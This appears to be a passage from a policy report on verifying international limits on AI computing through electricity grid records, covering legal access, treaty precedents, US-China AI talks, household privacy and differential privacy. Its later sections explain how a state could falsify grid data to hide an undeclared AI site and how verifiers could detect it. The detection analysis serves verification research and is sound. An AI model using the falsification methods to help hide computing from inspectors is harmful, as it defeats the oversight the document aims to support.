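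These laws stop companies from volunteering data, whether raw or summarised, but they don't stop a state from agreeing to share it. A government that cites them as a reason to refuse is therefore choosing not to share.

War gives even a willing state a reason to stop sharing grid data. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's energy regulator restricted the release of information about energy infrastructure. Russia has since repeatedly attacked Ukrainian power stations and substations. Russia stopped publishing its own oil production figures in 2023. Releasing less detail may not help, since even a regional total would show an enemy whether a recent strike had worked. A treaty could allow a state at war to suspend its reports, but the verifier would then lose the data when the state might badly want a secret AI programme.

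### Records the government does not hold

The US government could not simply hand over the country's meter readings, because it doesn't have them. The Energy Information Administration counted nearly 3,000 electricity distributors in 2017. Of these, 168 were investor-owned companies, which served 72 per cent of customers. State commissions, rather than the federal government, regulate most retail supply.

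Private companies own most American chemical plants, so the Chemical Weapons Convention could not have worked in the United States without a law binding those companies. In 1998 Congress passed one that requires them to file reports and admit international inspectors, and that protects their confidential business information from public release. A similar law could require utilities to report their largest customers to a federal agency, which would pass the records on.

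The United States accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention but set limits on inspections. The 1998 act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate ratified the convention on condition that no sample collected in the country would go to a foreign laboratory. The United States might well take the same position on raw meter readings and insist that they stay in the country.

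Collecting grid data can be slow even with a clear legal basis. After the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the European panel that investigated it had difficulty getting complete data from some generation and distribution companies. This happened even though the companies were dealing with engineers from friendly countries about a past event.

Governments have even less access to information about AI itself. In the United States, no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. The Chinese state has far more power over its companies, but several agencies share the job of supervising them, and some lack the technical skill. As a result, neither government receives the information it would need to report AI incidents to the other. Electricity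 records already exist, but a government needs the authority to obtain them, even if it plans to give the verifier only a summary.

### What states already share

Several existing arrangements are relevant to these objections. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, runs two of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a worldwide network that monitors for nuclear explosions. The IAEA receives data from devices it installs in nuclear plants. The 1991 START I treaty on nuclear weapons required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange measurements from their missile tests.

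| Arrangement | What states share | Who receives it | Level of detail | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Transparency Platform | Electricity demand, generation and outages | The public | Totals for each market zone; individual generating units from 100 MW | Operators can leave out the identity and location of transmission equipment that their state classes as sensitive |
| European Awareness System | Grid frequency, cross-border flows, total generation and each grid's condition | Other operators' control rooms | Live totals for each operator's area | The national operator controls its feed, though EU rules oblige it to send the data |
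| Test-ban monitoring | Seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and airborne-radioactivity readings | Every state that has signed the treaty | Raw readings from each station | The host state, which usually runs the station |
| IAEA remote data transmission | Camera images, seal checks and radiation measurements | The agency | Individual devices in individual plants | The host state, which can disconnect the devices |
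| START I telemetry | Measurements that a missile transmits in flight | The other party | Raw recordings of test flights | The testing state, in cases that the treaty lists |

The Transparency Platform is the only one of these that publishes electricity data. A 2013 EU regulation created it to give all electricity traders the same information. It publishes the output of a single 100 MW generating unit after five days. When a factory of the same size shuts down, the platform shows only the total consumption out of service across the market zone. A verifier could therefore see large producers but not the large consumers it needs to find. Germany and Luxembourg share a zone with an average demand of more than 50,000 MW, of which a 100 MW computing site would use 0.2 per cent.

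The Awareness System is more confidential and works in real time, but operators take part because their grids are physically connected. In November 2006, disconnecting one power line in northern Germany led to power cuts for more than 15 million households across Europe. This dependence can keep even hostile states cooperating. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had to coordinate with the Russian grid operator until they left the shared system in February 2025, almost three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The United States and China don't share a grid, so withholding data would not put either country at risk of a blackout.

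The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network is the best example of states sending raw measurements to an international body. Its design includes 321 stations, and a centre in Vienna passes their readings to all signatories. Governments built the stations for verification and chose the sites and instruments for that purpose, whereas grid data is collected for other reasons. Seismic waves also cross borders, so the network detected North Korea's nuclear tests although North Korea hosts no station and never signed the treaty. A data centre's electricity use produces no comparable signal abroad, so if a state withholds the meter readings, its neighbours can't supply them.

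A host state can also interrupt the network's data. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a Russian military test near the White Sea released radioactivity. Within days, several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting, and a Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary. The treaty has not entered into force, which weakens the legal duty to keep stations running. If a verifier depended on grid records, the agreement would need to treat a long gap in them as a possible violation.

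The IAEA's arrangements are a better model for confidentiality. Scher and colleagues cite the clause in its statute that forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work, and note that the agency still publishes detailed reports. Its standard safeguards agreement also limits requests to the minimum information the agency needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can examine the documents on the state's premises without taking a copy. Under a similar rule for grid data, the verifier's analysts would search the full records inside the operator's offices and leave with only a list of sites to visit. This would answer much of the objection to sharing raw data, and technical methods of releasing less than the full record could go further.

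The nuclear precedent fails mainly because nuclear monitoring covers less. The IAEA uses its own cameras and seals to monitor material that states have declared. Grid records belong to national companies and would have to cover every large electricity user, including businesses with no connection to AI. The IAEA's devices, like the test-ban stations, also depend on the host state's goodwill. In 2021, Iran let the agency's cameras keep recording but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras.

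START I comes closest to grid data sharing in one respect, because it made rivals hand over raw technical data they had gathered for another purpose. This may be why Scher and colleagues cite it as particularly relevant to monitoring how chips are used. Engineers took measurements during missile test flights to improve their designs, and the treaty required both sides to broadcast these measurements without encryption, with a few exceptions, and to exchange the recordings. But each side had already been intercepting the other's broadcasts for years, so the exchange partly confirmed what it could already hear. The exchange also covered a limited number of flights, and nobody could use the measurements to cut off a city's electricity, as they might with grid data.

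### The United States and China

If the United States and China shared the same kinds of grid data, China would give up more secrecy about its grid, while the United States would have more AI sites to reveal. The US government already publishes hourly electricity demand for each of its more than 60 balancing areas and monthly output for individual power stations. China mostly publishes national and provincial totals. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China.

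Grid data would be easier to collect in China than in the United States, because two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all of China's network. But this also gives one government control over nearly all the records. Falsifying data would take more people in the United States, which has thousands of utilities.

The United States and China would have to decide whether the verifier could share the records with them. If it kept them to itself, as the IAEA does, each government would have to trust analysts it didn't control. If it shared them, each would receive a list of the other's largest electricity users. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on verification based on their own analysis, which would favour sharing. As a compromise, the verifier might keep the national records and show the two governments only the evidence on suspected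 sites.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but their published agreements don't cover verifying limits on it. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue, which China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that competition between the two countries made such talks vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security.

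In September, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has any verification mechanism, and compares them to the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid misunderstandings. The incident channel was still not operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next talks would cover safety warnings and ways of testing advanced systems.

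Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He had also said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither position commits to limiting computing, and a verifier would have nothing to check without a limit.

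In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, who include researchers from both countries, discuss how governments could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that others can check. They describe approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits years of similar unofficial talks for the 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

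Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggests that official cooperation could start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The best grid data to start with would be a list of civilian data centres above 100 MW and their annual electricity use. Satellites can already see most of these sites, and the list would reveal almost nothing about how either country's grid works.

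## Privacy and commercial secrecy

Grid records describe the electricity use of households and companies, who may object to sharing the records even if their government agrees. Households could lose some privacy, and data-centre owners could lose an advantage over their rivals. The law protects the two groups differently.

### What a meter reveals about a home

In the 1980s the engineer George Hart showed that a meter outside a house can reveal which appliances are running inside. *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring* (Hart, 1992) describes his method in full. It looks for sudden steps in the total load. In Hart's example, a refrigerator draws 250 watts of active power and 200 volt-amperes of reactive power, so the total rises by those amounts when the motor starts and falls by them when it stops. Timing separates appliances that draw similar amounts of power, since a stove burner switches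 on and off every few seconds and an oven every few minutes.

In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989), Hart warned that police and burglars could use his technique for tracking appliances through a home's power use. His prototype, tested in three homes, caught 75 to 90 per cent of the on and off events of the appliances it had identified. He could see that one resident took showers at noon. In another house he could tell when someone had made the water bed, because its heater ran for shorter periods under blankets. He also wrote that he would be surprised if governments were not already watching foreign embassies this way, though he had no evidence.

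Recent tests suggest that recognising appliances in an unfamiliar home is still difficult. Ombiro (2026), in *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, used readings taken about every 8 seconds in 20 British homes to detect five common appliances. The software's average F1 score was 0.548 when it had trained on data from the same homes and 0.447 when the homes were new to it. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real uses detected, and a perfect detector scores 1. If those two shares were equal, a detector scoring 0.447 would miss more than half of the real uses, and more than half of its detections would be wrong.

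Liu and Fan (2026), in *Multi-Appliance Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Label-Preserving Aggregate Recomposition and Prediction Consistency*, did better with readings every 6 to 8 seconds. Their average F1 scores on three datasets were 0.76, 0.74 and 0.66, but they tested only one unfamiliar home in each. In the home with the lowest average, the F1 score was 0.82 for the refrigerator and 0.27 for the microwave.

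Half-hourly readings reveal much less about appliances. In *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (2026), Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues found them too coarse to identify most appliances in Irish homes. In the one household used for calibration, the readings added little accuracy beyond what a short questionnaire provided. Large, long-lasting loads were the exception. The researchers' software flagged car charging in 283 of 2,968 homes, although they had no independent record of which households owned an electric car.

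Electricity readings reveal a household's routine more easily than its appliances. Cuijpers and Koops point out in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (2012) that even daily readings show when people are away, and that changes in the timing of energy use could suggest that a family is observing Ramadan.

A verifier looking for computers in a home would need only the home's total electricity use for each month. A steady 5 kW load, enough for about three H100s with cooling, uses 120 kWh a day, while a typical British home uses about 7 kWh.

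### The Naperville case

Police could use the same kind of search to find people growing cannabis under lamps, and US judges have considered that possibility. Naperville, an Illinois city that owns its electricity utility, gave residents smart meters that recorded their use every 15 minutes, and kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not opt out, and a group of them sued under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided the case in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018).

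The judges held that collecting the readings was a search. They relied on a 2001 Supreme Court ruling that police had searched a house when they used a thermal camera to infer that someone was growing cannabis inside. Meter readings allowed the same inference and could reveal more. The city argued that residents had given up their privacy by buying electricity from it, but the judges replied that nobody has a real choice about having power at home.

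The judges nevertheless found the search reasonable, because the city's utility staff, not police, collected the readings, which helped modernise the grid. The city had also promised not to give customer data to outsiders, including the police, without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that their conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or if officials outside the utility could get them more easily.

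Each of these reasons would be weaker for a verifier, which would be an outside body looking for violations. But the judges were ruling on one city's programme, and they accepted the residents' claims about the data as true because the case had not reached trial. They found that collecting the data was a search, but Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that this finding might last only until smart meters come into general public use. Most American homes now have one. In 2011 another federal appeals court let investigators obtain a customer's ordinary electricity records from a utility without a warrant, so monthly totals may have less protection than 15-minute readings.

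### The Dutch dispute

The Dutch government met stronger resistance in parliament to its 2008 proposal for compulsory smart meters in every household. The meters would send network operators electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour. Anyone who refused a meter risked a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison.

The national data protection authority objected, and the minister agreed that energy suppliers would need a customer's consent for the detailed readings. Daily readings would still go to suppliers without consent. The lower house passed the bills in July 2008.

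The Dutch consumers' association then commissioned Cuijpers and Koops, two legal scholars, to test the plan against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The article protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with them only if the law provides for the interference, its purpose is one the article lists, such as national security, and it is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity requires a pressing social need, a benefit in proportion to the intrusion, and the lack of a less intrusive way to achieve the same aim.

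Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the plan failed the necessity test. The government had not shown that sending readings outside the home would save more energy than showing them on an indoor display, which might work as well or better. The Senate refused the bills in April 2009, and in February 2011 parliament adopted a revised version that let households refuse a smart meter or ask the operator to stop reading it. Without the customer's consent, operators could take only occasional readings, mainly for bills and two-monthly summaries, plus any they needed to run the network.

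The Dutch episode was a political defeat, not a court ruling, and the fullest account comes from the scholars whose report helped to cause it. Still, any European government sharing household readings with a verifier would have to meet the necessity test. National security is a permitted purpose, but the government would have to explain why readings from large sites were not enough.

### EU rules on meter data

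The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers household meter readings because they relate to identifiable people. The readings can be used without consent in some cases, such as when a national law requires a company to hand them over. That law must serve a public interest and be proportionate. Sending personal data to an international organisation requires additional safeguards, which a binding agreement with the verifier could provide.

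Directive (EU) 2019/944 gives electricity customers access to their own meter readings and lets them share these with companies of their choice, for example to compare tariffs. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1162 sets out how customers give and withdraw permission. These rules would not help a verifier, because the owner of an undeclared site would refuse. The verifier would need a law that gives it access without the customer's permission.

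The data protection regulation covers only living people, not companies. The 2019 directive requires grid operators to keep commercially sensitive information confidential, except where another law requires disclosure. A European government could therefore give a verifier the readings from a 10 MW data centre without raising most of the questions that troubled the Dutch Senate.

### Moving the search to smaller meters

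The obvious way to protect households is to leave their meters out. This works while undeclared sites are large, but a government that knew the cut-off could split its computing into smaller ones. Each time the verifier responded by lowering the cut-off, it would have to examine many more customers. In Britain, the ceiling of 3,000 customers at 10 MW rises in proportion as the cut-off falls:

| Smallest average load examined | H100s with cooling | Most customers Britain could have above it |
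|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| 1 MW | 650 | 30,000 |
| 100 kW | 65 | 300,000 |
| 5 kW | 3 | 6 million |

At 100 kW the search would include hotels, schools, farms and blocks of flats that share one meter. Some of their meter readings are personal data, for example when a farmer runs the business in his own name and the farmhouse is on the same meter. At 5 kW the search would reach homes, where the case for privacy is strongest. Homes were also the main concern of the Dutch Senate and the Naperville judges.

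A state hiding AI chips would have good reasons to stop well short of spreading them across homes. It would need more than 3,000 homes for 10,000 H100s, and training one model over household internet connections would be slow because the chips need to exchange results at every step. Running a finished model is easier to split up, since each small group of chips can answer different requests. The hardest sites to detect would probably be those drawing around 100 kW, which could have fast data links but would resemble many small businesses in their electricity use.

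### What a load curve tells a rival

Competitors can learn commercially valuable information from a company's load curve, the record of its power use over time, including a site's computing capacity. A site that peaks at 100 MW could hold about 65,000 H100s, or about 46,000 of the newer chips in Nvidia's DGX B200. A competitor who knew from suppliers which chips the owner had bought could estimate the number fairly closely.

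The load curve also shows utilisation. If a site contracted for 100 MW has never drawn more than 60 MW, part of it is probably empty or idle. Customers renting computing there could use that fact to demand a discount, and a rival could use it to judge how soon the owner might expand.

The most sensitive information in grid data may be the timing of training. Suppose a site draws a nearly constant 100 MW for 90 days, and then its power use drops sharply. The 216,000 MWh it used would support about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, using the earlier assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed and adding 20 per cent for cooling. A rival could guess that a training run of up to that size had just ended and that a new model was on the way, though the site might instead have run several jobs at once. The electricity data would not reveal the model's design or training data.

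Some information about data centres is already public. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and companies announce the size of their largest projects. Under EU energy-market rules, supply contracts with customers able to use more than 600,000 MWh a year (about 68 MW on average) also count as wholesale trades. Companies in that market must publish information likely to move prices, which can include a planned shutdown of a large plant. Rivals would still learn a lot more from a data centre's half-hourly load curve.

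EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A load curve could meet all three conditions. But the 2016 directive that sets these conditions does not override laws that require companies to give information to public authorities. A company therefore has a stronger trade-secret argument against publishing its load curve than against giving it to a verifier in confidence.

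A verifier would most like to know an AI company's capacity, utilisation and timing, which the company would want to hide from rivals. Blurring the company's electricity-use curve would hide this information from both. The company would have to rely on rules about who may read the data and penalties for leaking it.

### Releasing less than the full record

The simplest way to release less data is to share records only for sites above a certain size, which excludes homes and most businesses. The verifier then gets no data on smaller sites. With a 1 MW cut-off, a 0.9 MW site could hold about 590 H100s and complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft treaty forbids, in about 20 days.

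Area totals protect individual customers by combining their readings, but they don't show the verifier where each load is or how it varies over time. Privacy rules can also prevent a utility from releasing the total. Under a "15/15" rule, used in US states including Colorado and Illinois, a utility may release a total only if it covers at least 15 customers and none accounts for more than 15 per cent of it. A 10 MW site in an area that uses 40 MW accounts for 25 per cent, so the utility would withhold the total. The missing total might still suggest to the verifier that the area has a large customer.

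Delaying the data can keep the verifier from acting in time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish the forbidden training run in just over a day, and a month's delay would give the state time to move the chips, though the building and its grid connection would remain. Delay does little to protect a household's privacy, because its routine may be the same a year later. It protects companies better, because the end of a training run reveals little new once the model is released.

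If the verifier's analysts could search the records only in the operator's offices, as in the arrangement based on nuclear inspections, they could not try new methods on the data later or take their time comparing it with satellite images. The operator would also see the analysts' questions, which might reveal which sites they already suspected.

Questions that look harmless can still reveal one customer's electricity use. An analyst could ask for a street's total use and then for the total without number 12. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives number 12's use. To prevent this, the operator would have to check each new question against the earlier ones.

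An operator could apply an agreed rule and report only the customers that match it, such as those above 5 MW with a load factor above 0.9. Other customers' readings would stay with the operator. The verifier would not see any site that the rule missed, including an AI service whose load rises and falls with user demand, and could not tell whether the operator had applied the rule properly. Checking a random sample of the unreported customers would reduce both problems but would reveal some of their data.

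Alarms are the least intrusive way to extend the search to homes, but they would produce many false leads. If one in a thousand of Britain's roughly 28 million homes used more than 100 kWh a day for a month, the operator would report 28,000 addresses. Some would have heated pools or several electric cars, and others would have cannabis farms. Telling the police about the farms would put the data to a new purpose. A treaty could forbid this, but Cuijpers and Koops identify this kind of gradual extension as one of the causes of the Dutch failure.

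### Adding noise to the totals

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that published figures reveal very little about any one customer. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. The operator adds random noise to each figure, chosen so that for any possible set of results S,

P(S with the customer) ≤ e^ε · P(S without the customer)

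and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. P is the probability of publishing a result in S, and ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. At ε = 1, including a customer can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely or as unlikely.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero. Its standard deviation is √2 · Δ / ε, where Δ is the largest total change one customer can make to the published figures. If the operator publishes only an area's total load averaged over a year, a home that never uses more than 5 kW can change that figure by at most 5 kW. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7 kW, and the load of a 10 MW site would be about 1,400 times that.

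Publishing more figures requires more noise, because the same home affects each of them. The table uses ε = 1 for the whole year:

| Customer to hide | Figures published for the area | Standard deviation of the noise in each | 10 MW site, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kW home | One yearly average | 7 kW | 1,400 |
| 5 kW home | 52 weekly averages | 370 kW | 27 |
| 5 kW home | 17,520 half-hourly readings | 124 MW | 0.08 |
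| 100 kW business | One yearly average | 140 kW | 71 |
| 10 MW firm | One yearly average | 14 MW | 0.7 |

Noise large enough to hide one home's electricity use would hardly affect the search for a 10 MW site, provided the operator published weekly or yearly averages. In an area that receives 40 MW, the noise in the yearly average would be far smaller than the 0.4 MW error already in the energy balance. The noise would not hide 2,000 homes in one area each running 5 kW of computers, because together they would add 10 MW, but it would hide them if the state put each home in a different area.

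Noise that hides a 10 MW firm also hides an undeclared site of that size, however the verifier analyses the data. If the verifier's alarm sounds in 5 per cent of areas without such a firm, the privacy guarantee at ε = 1 means it can sound in at most 13.6 per cent of areas that have one, so the verifier would miss at least 86 per cent of undeclared 10 MW sites. Averaging 100 separately noised copies of the figure would cut the noise to 1.4 MW and reveal the undeclared site, but it would also expose every legitimate firm of the same size.

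An operator could combine the methods by publishing noisy yearly averages for homes and small businesses and letting the verifier confidentially read larger customers' individual records. With enough noise to hide a 100 kW business, even a 1 MW site would stand out by about seven standard deviations, if the verifier had a reliable estimate of the area's expected use.

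## How a state or operator could falsify the record

Most research on false grid data deals with intruders who corrupt the records. A verifier has more to fear from a state that deliberately falsifies the records it supplies, because the state controls the sensors and the archive and is also the one explaining any anomalies in them.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, point out that to falsify the readings an intruder needs the current layout of the grid, which changes with every repair and outage and which normally only the control centre has. The intruder must also alter meters in guarded substations, or change their readings before the control centre uses them. The operator wants correct readings as much as the verifier does, so it would help to find the intruder.

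A state already knows its grid's layout and controls the meters. It doesn't need to mislead its own engineers, who could keep using the true readings while the verifier received an altered copy. The scheme's weakness is that a true record remains in the country, along with people who know the copy was altered. A grid company that falsified data without its government's knowledge would be easier to catch, because the government could help the verifier compare the company's records with those of other companies.

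Monitoring the data network helps mainly against intruders. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested detection software on recorded messages between grid equipment. The software caught 87 to 98 per cent of attacks that disturbed the structure of the traffic, but only 11 to 35 per cent of those that changed the values inside otherwise ordinary messages. A state editing its own data would change those values, or edit the archive and send no unusual messages.

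A state could also falsely blame hackers for a mismatch in the data. In a research agenda on treaty monitoring, Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL, 2010) asked how a host country might use distraction or sleight of hand to discredit data authentication. Blaming hackers might not convince the verifier, but it could delay an inspection by weeks, and a large cluster needs only days to finish a forbidden run.

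### Altering customers' records

The simplest falsifications concern the meter readings of a single site. Each one leaves other records that no longer match, so the state has to alter those too:

| Method | What else the state must alter | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the site off the list of metered customers | Reported losses, so that the energy balance closes | Losses that rise although the network hasn't changed |
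| Credit its power to other customers | Their bills and the readings stored in their meters | Bills or meters that disagree with the shared copy |
| Move its power to another substation | Readings on the lines that connect the two | An independent sensor on one of those lines |
| Replace its readings with invented ones | Every other record of the same hours | Readings that lack normal meter error |
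| Let the data feed fail at convenient times | Nothing | The timing of the gaps |

A state or operator could also make a false entry in a register, such as listing a data centre as a smelter. This requires none of these changes because the readings stay true.

A state could attribute the missing power to homes, since privacy rules would probably keep their individual readings from the verifier. If the substation's reading is accurate, the state has to spread the power among that substation's customers. Spreading 10 MW over 5,000 homes would add 2 kW to each, or 48 kWh a day, about seven times what a typical British home uses, which would stand out even in a noisy weekly total. Over 100,000 homes, the same power would add 2.4 kWh a day to each, which a cold week or local uptake of electric heating might explain. A verifier that accepts totals for homes should therefore ask for a separate total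 for each substation, with the number of homes it covers.

### How operators test their readings

Operators check readings against one another through state estimation, a calculation that infers the condition of the whole grid from many measurements. Its simplest form is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, such as the power flowing on each line and the power used at each substation. The list x holds the n unknowns that describe the grid's condition, chiefly the voltage angle at each substation. H is a table of numbers, determined by the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, that turns x into the readings perfect meters would give. The last term, e, is the meters' error. The operator has more readings than unknowns and chooses the x that best fits the readings, giving more weight to accurate meters.

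The test then looks at what the fitted x leaves unexplained. Each reading has a residual r, the difference between the measured value and the fitted one, and the operator calculates

J = Σ (r / σ)²

where σ is the typical error of each meter. If the errors are random and follow a normal distribution, J averages m − n. Operators set a threshold that honest readings exceed only rarely, for example 1 per cent of the time, and investigate when J passes it. This works well on a broken meter, because its reading disagrees with those around it.

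It doesn't work on a forger who alters many readings together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in the conference version of their paper, proved that a false change of the form Hc passes the test for any list of numbers c. The proof takes one line:

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The best fit moves from x to x + c, but the residuals stay the same, so J doesn't change. The forged readings match a different condition of the same grid that could really have occurred. In simulations on a test system of 300 substations with 1,122 meters, the 2011 paper found that changing 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one unknown. It also proved that a forger who controls more than m − n meters can always find a change that leaves the residuals the same, and a state controls all m meters.

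### A triangle of three substations

In a simple example, identical lines join each pair of three substations, A, B and C. A power station at A generates 200 MW, and customers at B and C use 100 MW each. An undeclared computing site uses 50 MW of the power at C. To hide it, the state attributes that 50 MW to B, perhaps because B has a large factory, and reports that B uses 150 MW and C uses 50 MW.

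Because the lines are identical, two-thirds of any power sent from A to B takes the direct line and one-third goes round through C. The same split applies to power sent from A to C. Of the 150 MW supposedly going to B, 100 MW would take the direct line and 50 MW the long way. Of the 50 MW going to C, 33.3 MW would go directly and 16.7 MW through B. Adding these gives the flows that the state has to report:

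| Reading | True (MW) | Reported (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation at A | 200 | 200 |
| Use at B | 100 | 150 |
| Use at C | 100 | 50 |
| Line A to B | 100 | 116.7 |
| Line A to C | 100 | 83.3 |
| Line C to B | 0 | 33.3 |

If the state changed only the figures for electricity use at B and C, the test would detect it. With six readings, two unknown angles and a typical meter error of 1 MW, J exceeds 13.3 only 1 per cent of the time when the readings are honest. Changing those two figures alone would raise it to about 1,250. If the state also changed the three line readings to match, the five changes together would have the form Hc, and J would return to its honest value.

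Suppose the verifier has its own sensor on the line from A to C, and it reads 100 MW where the state reports 83.3 MW. Using the verifier's reading in the calculation instead of the state's raises J to about 230, which exposes the lie. Smaller lies are harder to detect, because the flow on that line changes by only a third of the power that the state moves. If the hidden site drew 10 MW, the verifier's reading would differ from the state's by 3.3 MW, about 2.4 times the combined error of two 1 MW meters. A day of readings would probably reveal a lie of that size, provided the errors were random.

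A state that knew about the sensor could falsify the record more convincingly. It could report the true 100 MW from A to C, and claim 250 MW of generation at A, 200 MW of use at B, 150 MW on the line from A to B and 50 MW on the line from C to B. These figures are consistent, and C still appears to use 50 MW. But the state would have to invent 50 MW of generation and 100 MW of consumption, which it might have to support with false fuel records. If there were a second protected sensor on the output of A, no set of false figures would be consistent.

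### How many sensors a verifier would need

The triangle has two unknowns, so it needs two protected sensors, and the same rule holds for larger grids. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect changes of the form Hc. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) points out that such a set has as many meters as the grid has unknowns, which could mean several hundred in a large system.

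Bi and Zhang then looked for cheaper protection for only part of the grid. They proved that a chosen group of unknowns is safe if the protected meters alone are enough to calculate it, and that otherwise a forger can alter it without detection. Finding the smallest set of meters that protects a group is computationally hard, but for a 300-substation system their approximate method came close to the best answer in seconds, where an exact method might take days. A verifier could use their method to protect the areas where a large site could most easily hide, such as those with spare grid capacity and good data links.

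All these results assume that H is true. That is reasonable for an operator defending its own grid, but a verifier would get H from the state. In the triangle, the state could report the true 100 MW on the line from A to C, 100 MW from A to B and 50 MW from C to B, with 150 MW used at B and 50 MW at C. These flows are impossible on three identical lines, but they become possible if the state also claims that the line from A to B has 50 per cent more reactance than the others. The reactance of an overhead line grows roughly in proportion to its length, so the claim would imply that the line is 50 per cent longer than it looks from a satellite. However, extra equipment on a line can also change its reactance, and an inspector might have to look for it on site.

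The verifier can avoid relying on H by measuring the power on every line connected to a substation. Sensors on both of C's lines would show 100 MW arriving from A and nothing leaving for B. By conservation of energy, C must then be using 100 MW, whatever the state says about the lines. This method needs more sensors per substation and checks only the substations that have them.

### Lies that fit the physics

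The equation z = Hx + e only approximates how power flows in real grids, which use alternating current. Hoque and colleagues note that a forger who relies on the approximation will generally leave errors that the full calculation detects, but a forger who has the full equations leaves none. On a simulated grid with 14 substations, 72 readings and 27 unknowns, Hoque and colleagues showed that a forger with the full equations can swap one possible condition of the grid for another without changing any residual.

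A forger may not need the grid's full equations. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) used past readings and the general form of the power equations to build false readings for simulated grids of 14 to 200 substations, without knowing the specific network. Readings that stay close enough to some possible condition of the grid will pass any test that checks only whether they agree with one another, and the paper concludes that this weakness doesn't depend on what the forger knows. Being able to forge readings without the full equations matters more for intruders than for states, which have both the equations and the past readings.

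Tests that follow the grid over time are better at detecting false data. Hoque and colleagues compared two such tests on a 118-substation grid, both set to raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time. One forecast the next value from recent ones, and a forger could evade it by falsifying the data gradually enough for the forecast to adapt. The other learned which conditions normally occur together, and it detected every falsification that grew by at least 0.05 degrees of voltage angle per time step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48 per cent, while the forecasting test detected 14 per cent.

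An undeclared site may fill with chips over months, so a state could increase its falsification just as slowly. Both tests also use past records to establish what is normal, and the same state supplies those records. The tests would work better if they used only records from before the agreement began, when the state had less reason to falsify anything.

Invented readings may also contain too little random error. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) examines forgeries by machine-learning models trained on a grid's past data. Such a model can learn the predictable part of a reading but cannot predict random meter error, so its output tends to fit the equations better than real readings do. The usual test raises an alarm only when J is too high, so it misses these forgeries. The paper adds an alarm for when J is too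 low. In simulations, this alarm caught up to 99 per cent of the forgeries from three such models, while the usual test caught at most 5 per cent with a similar rate of false alarms.

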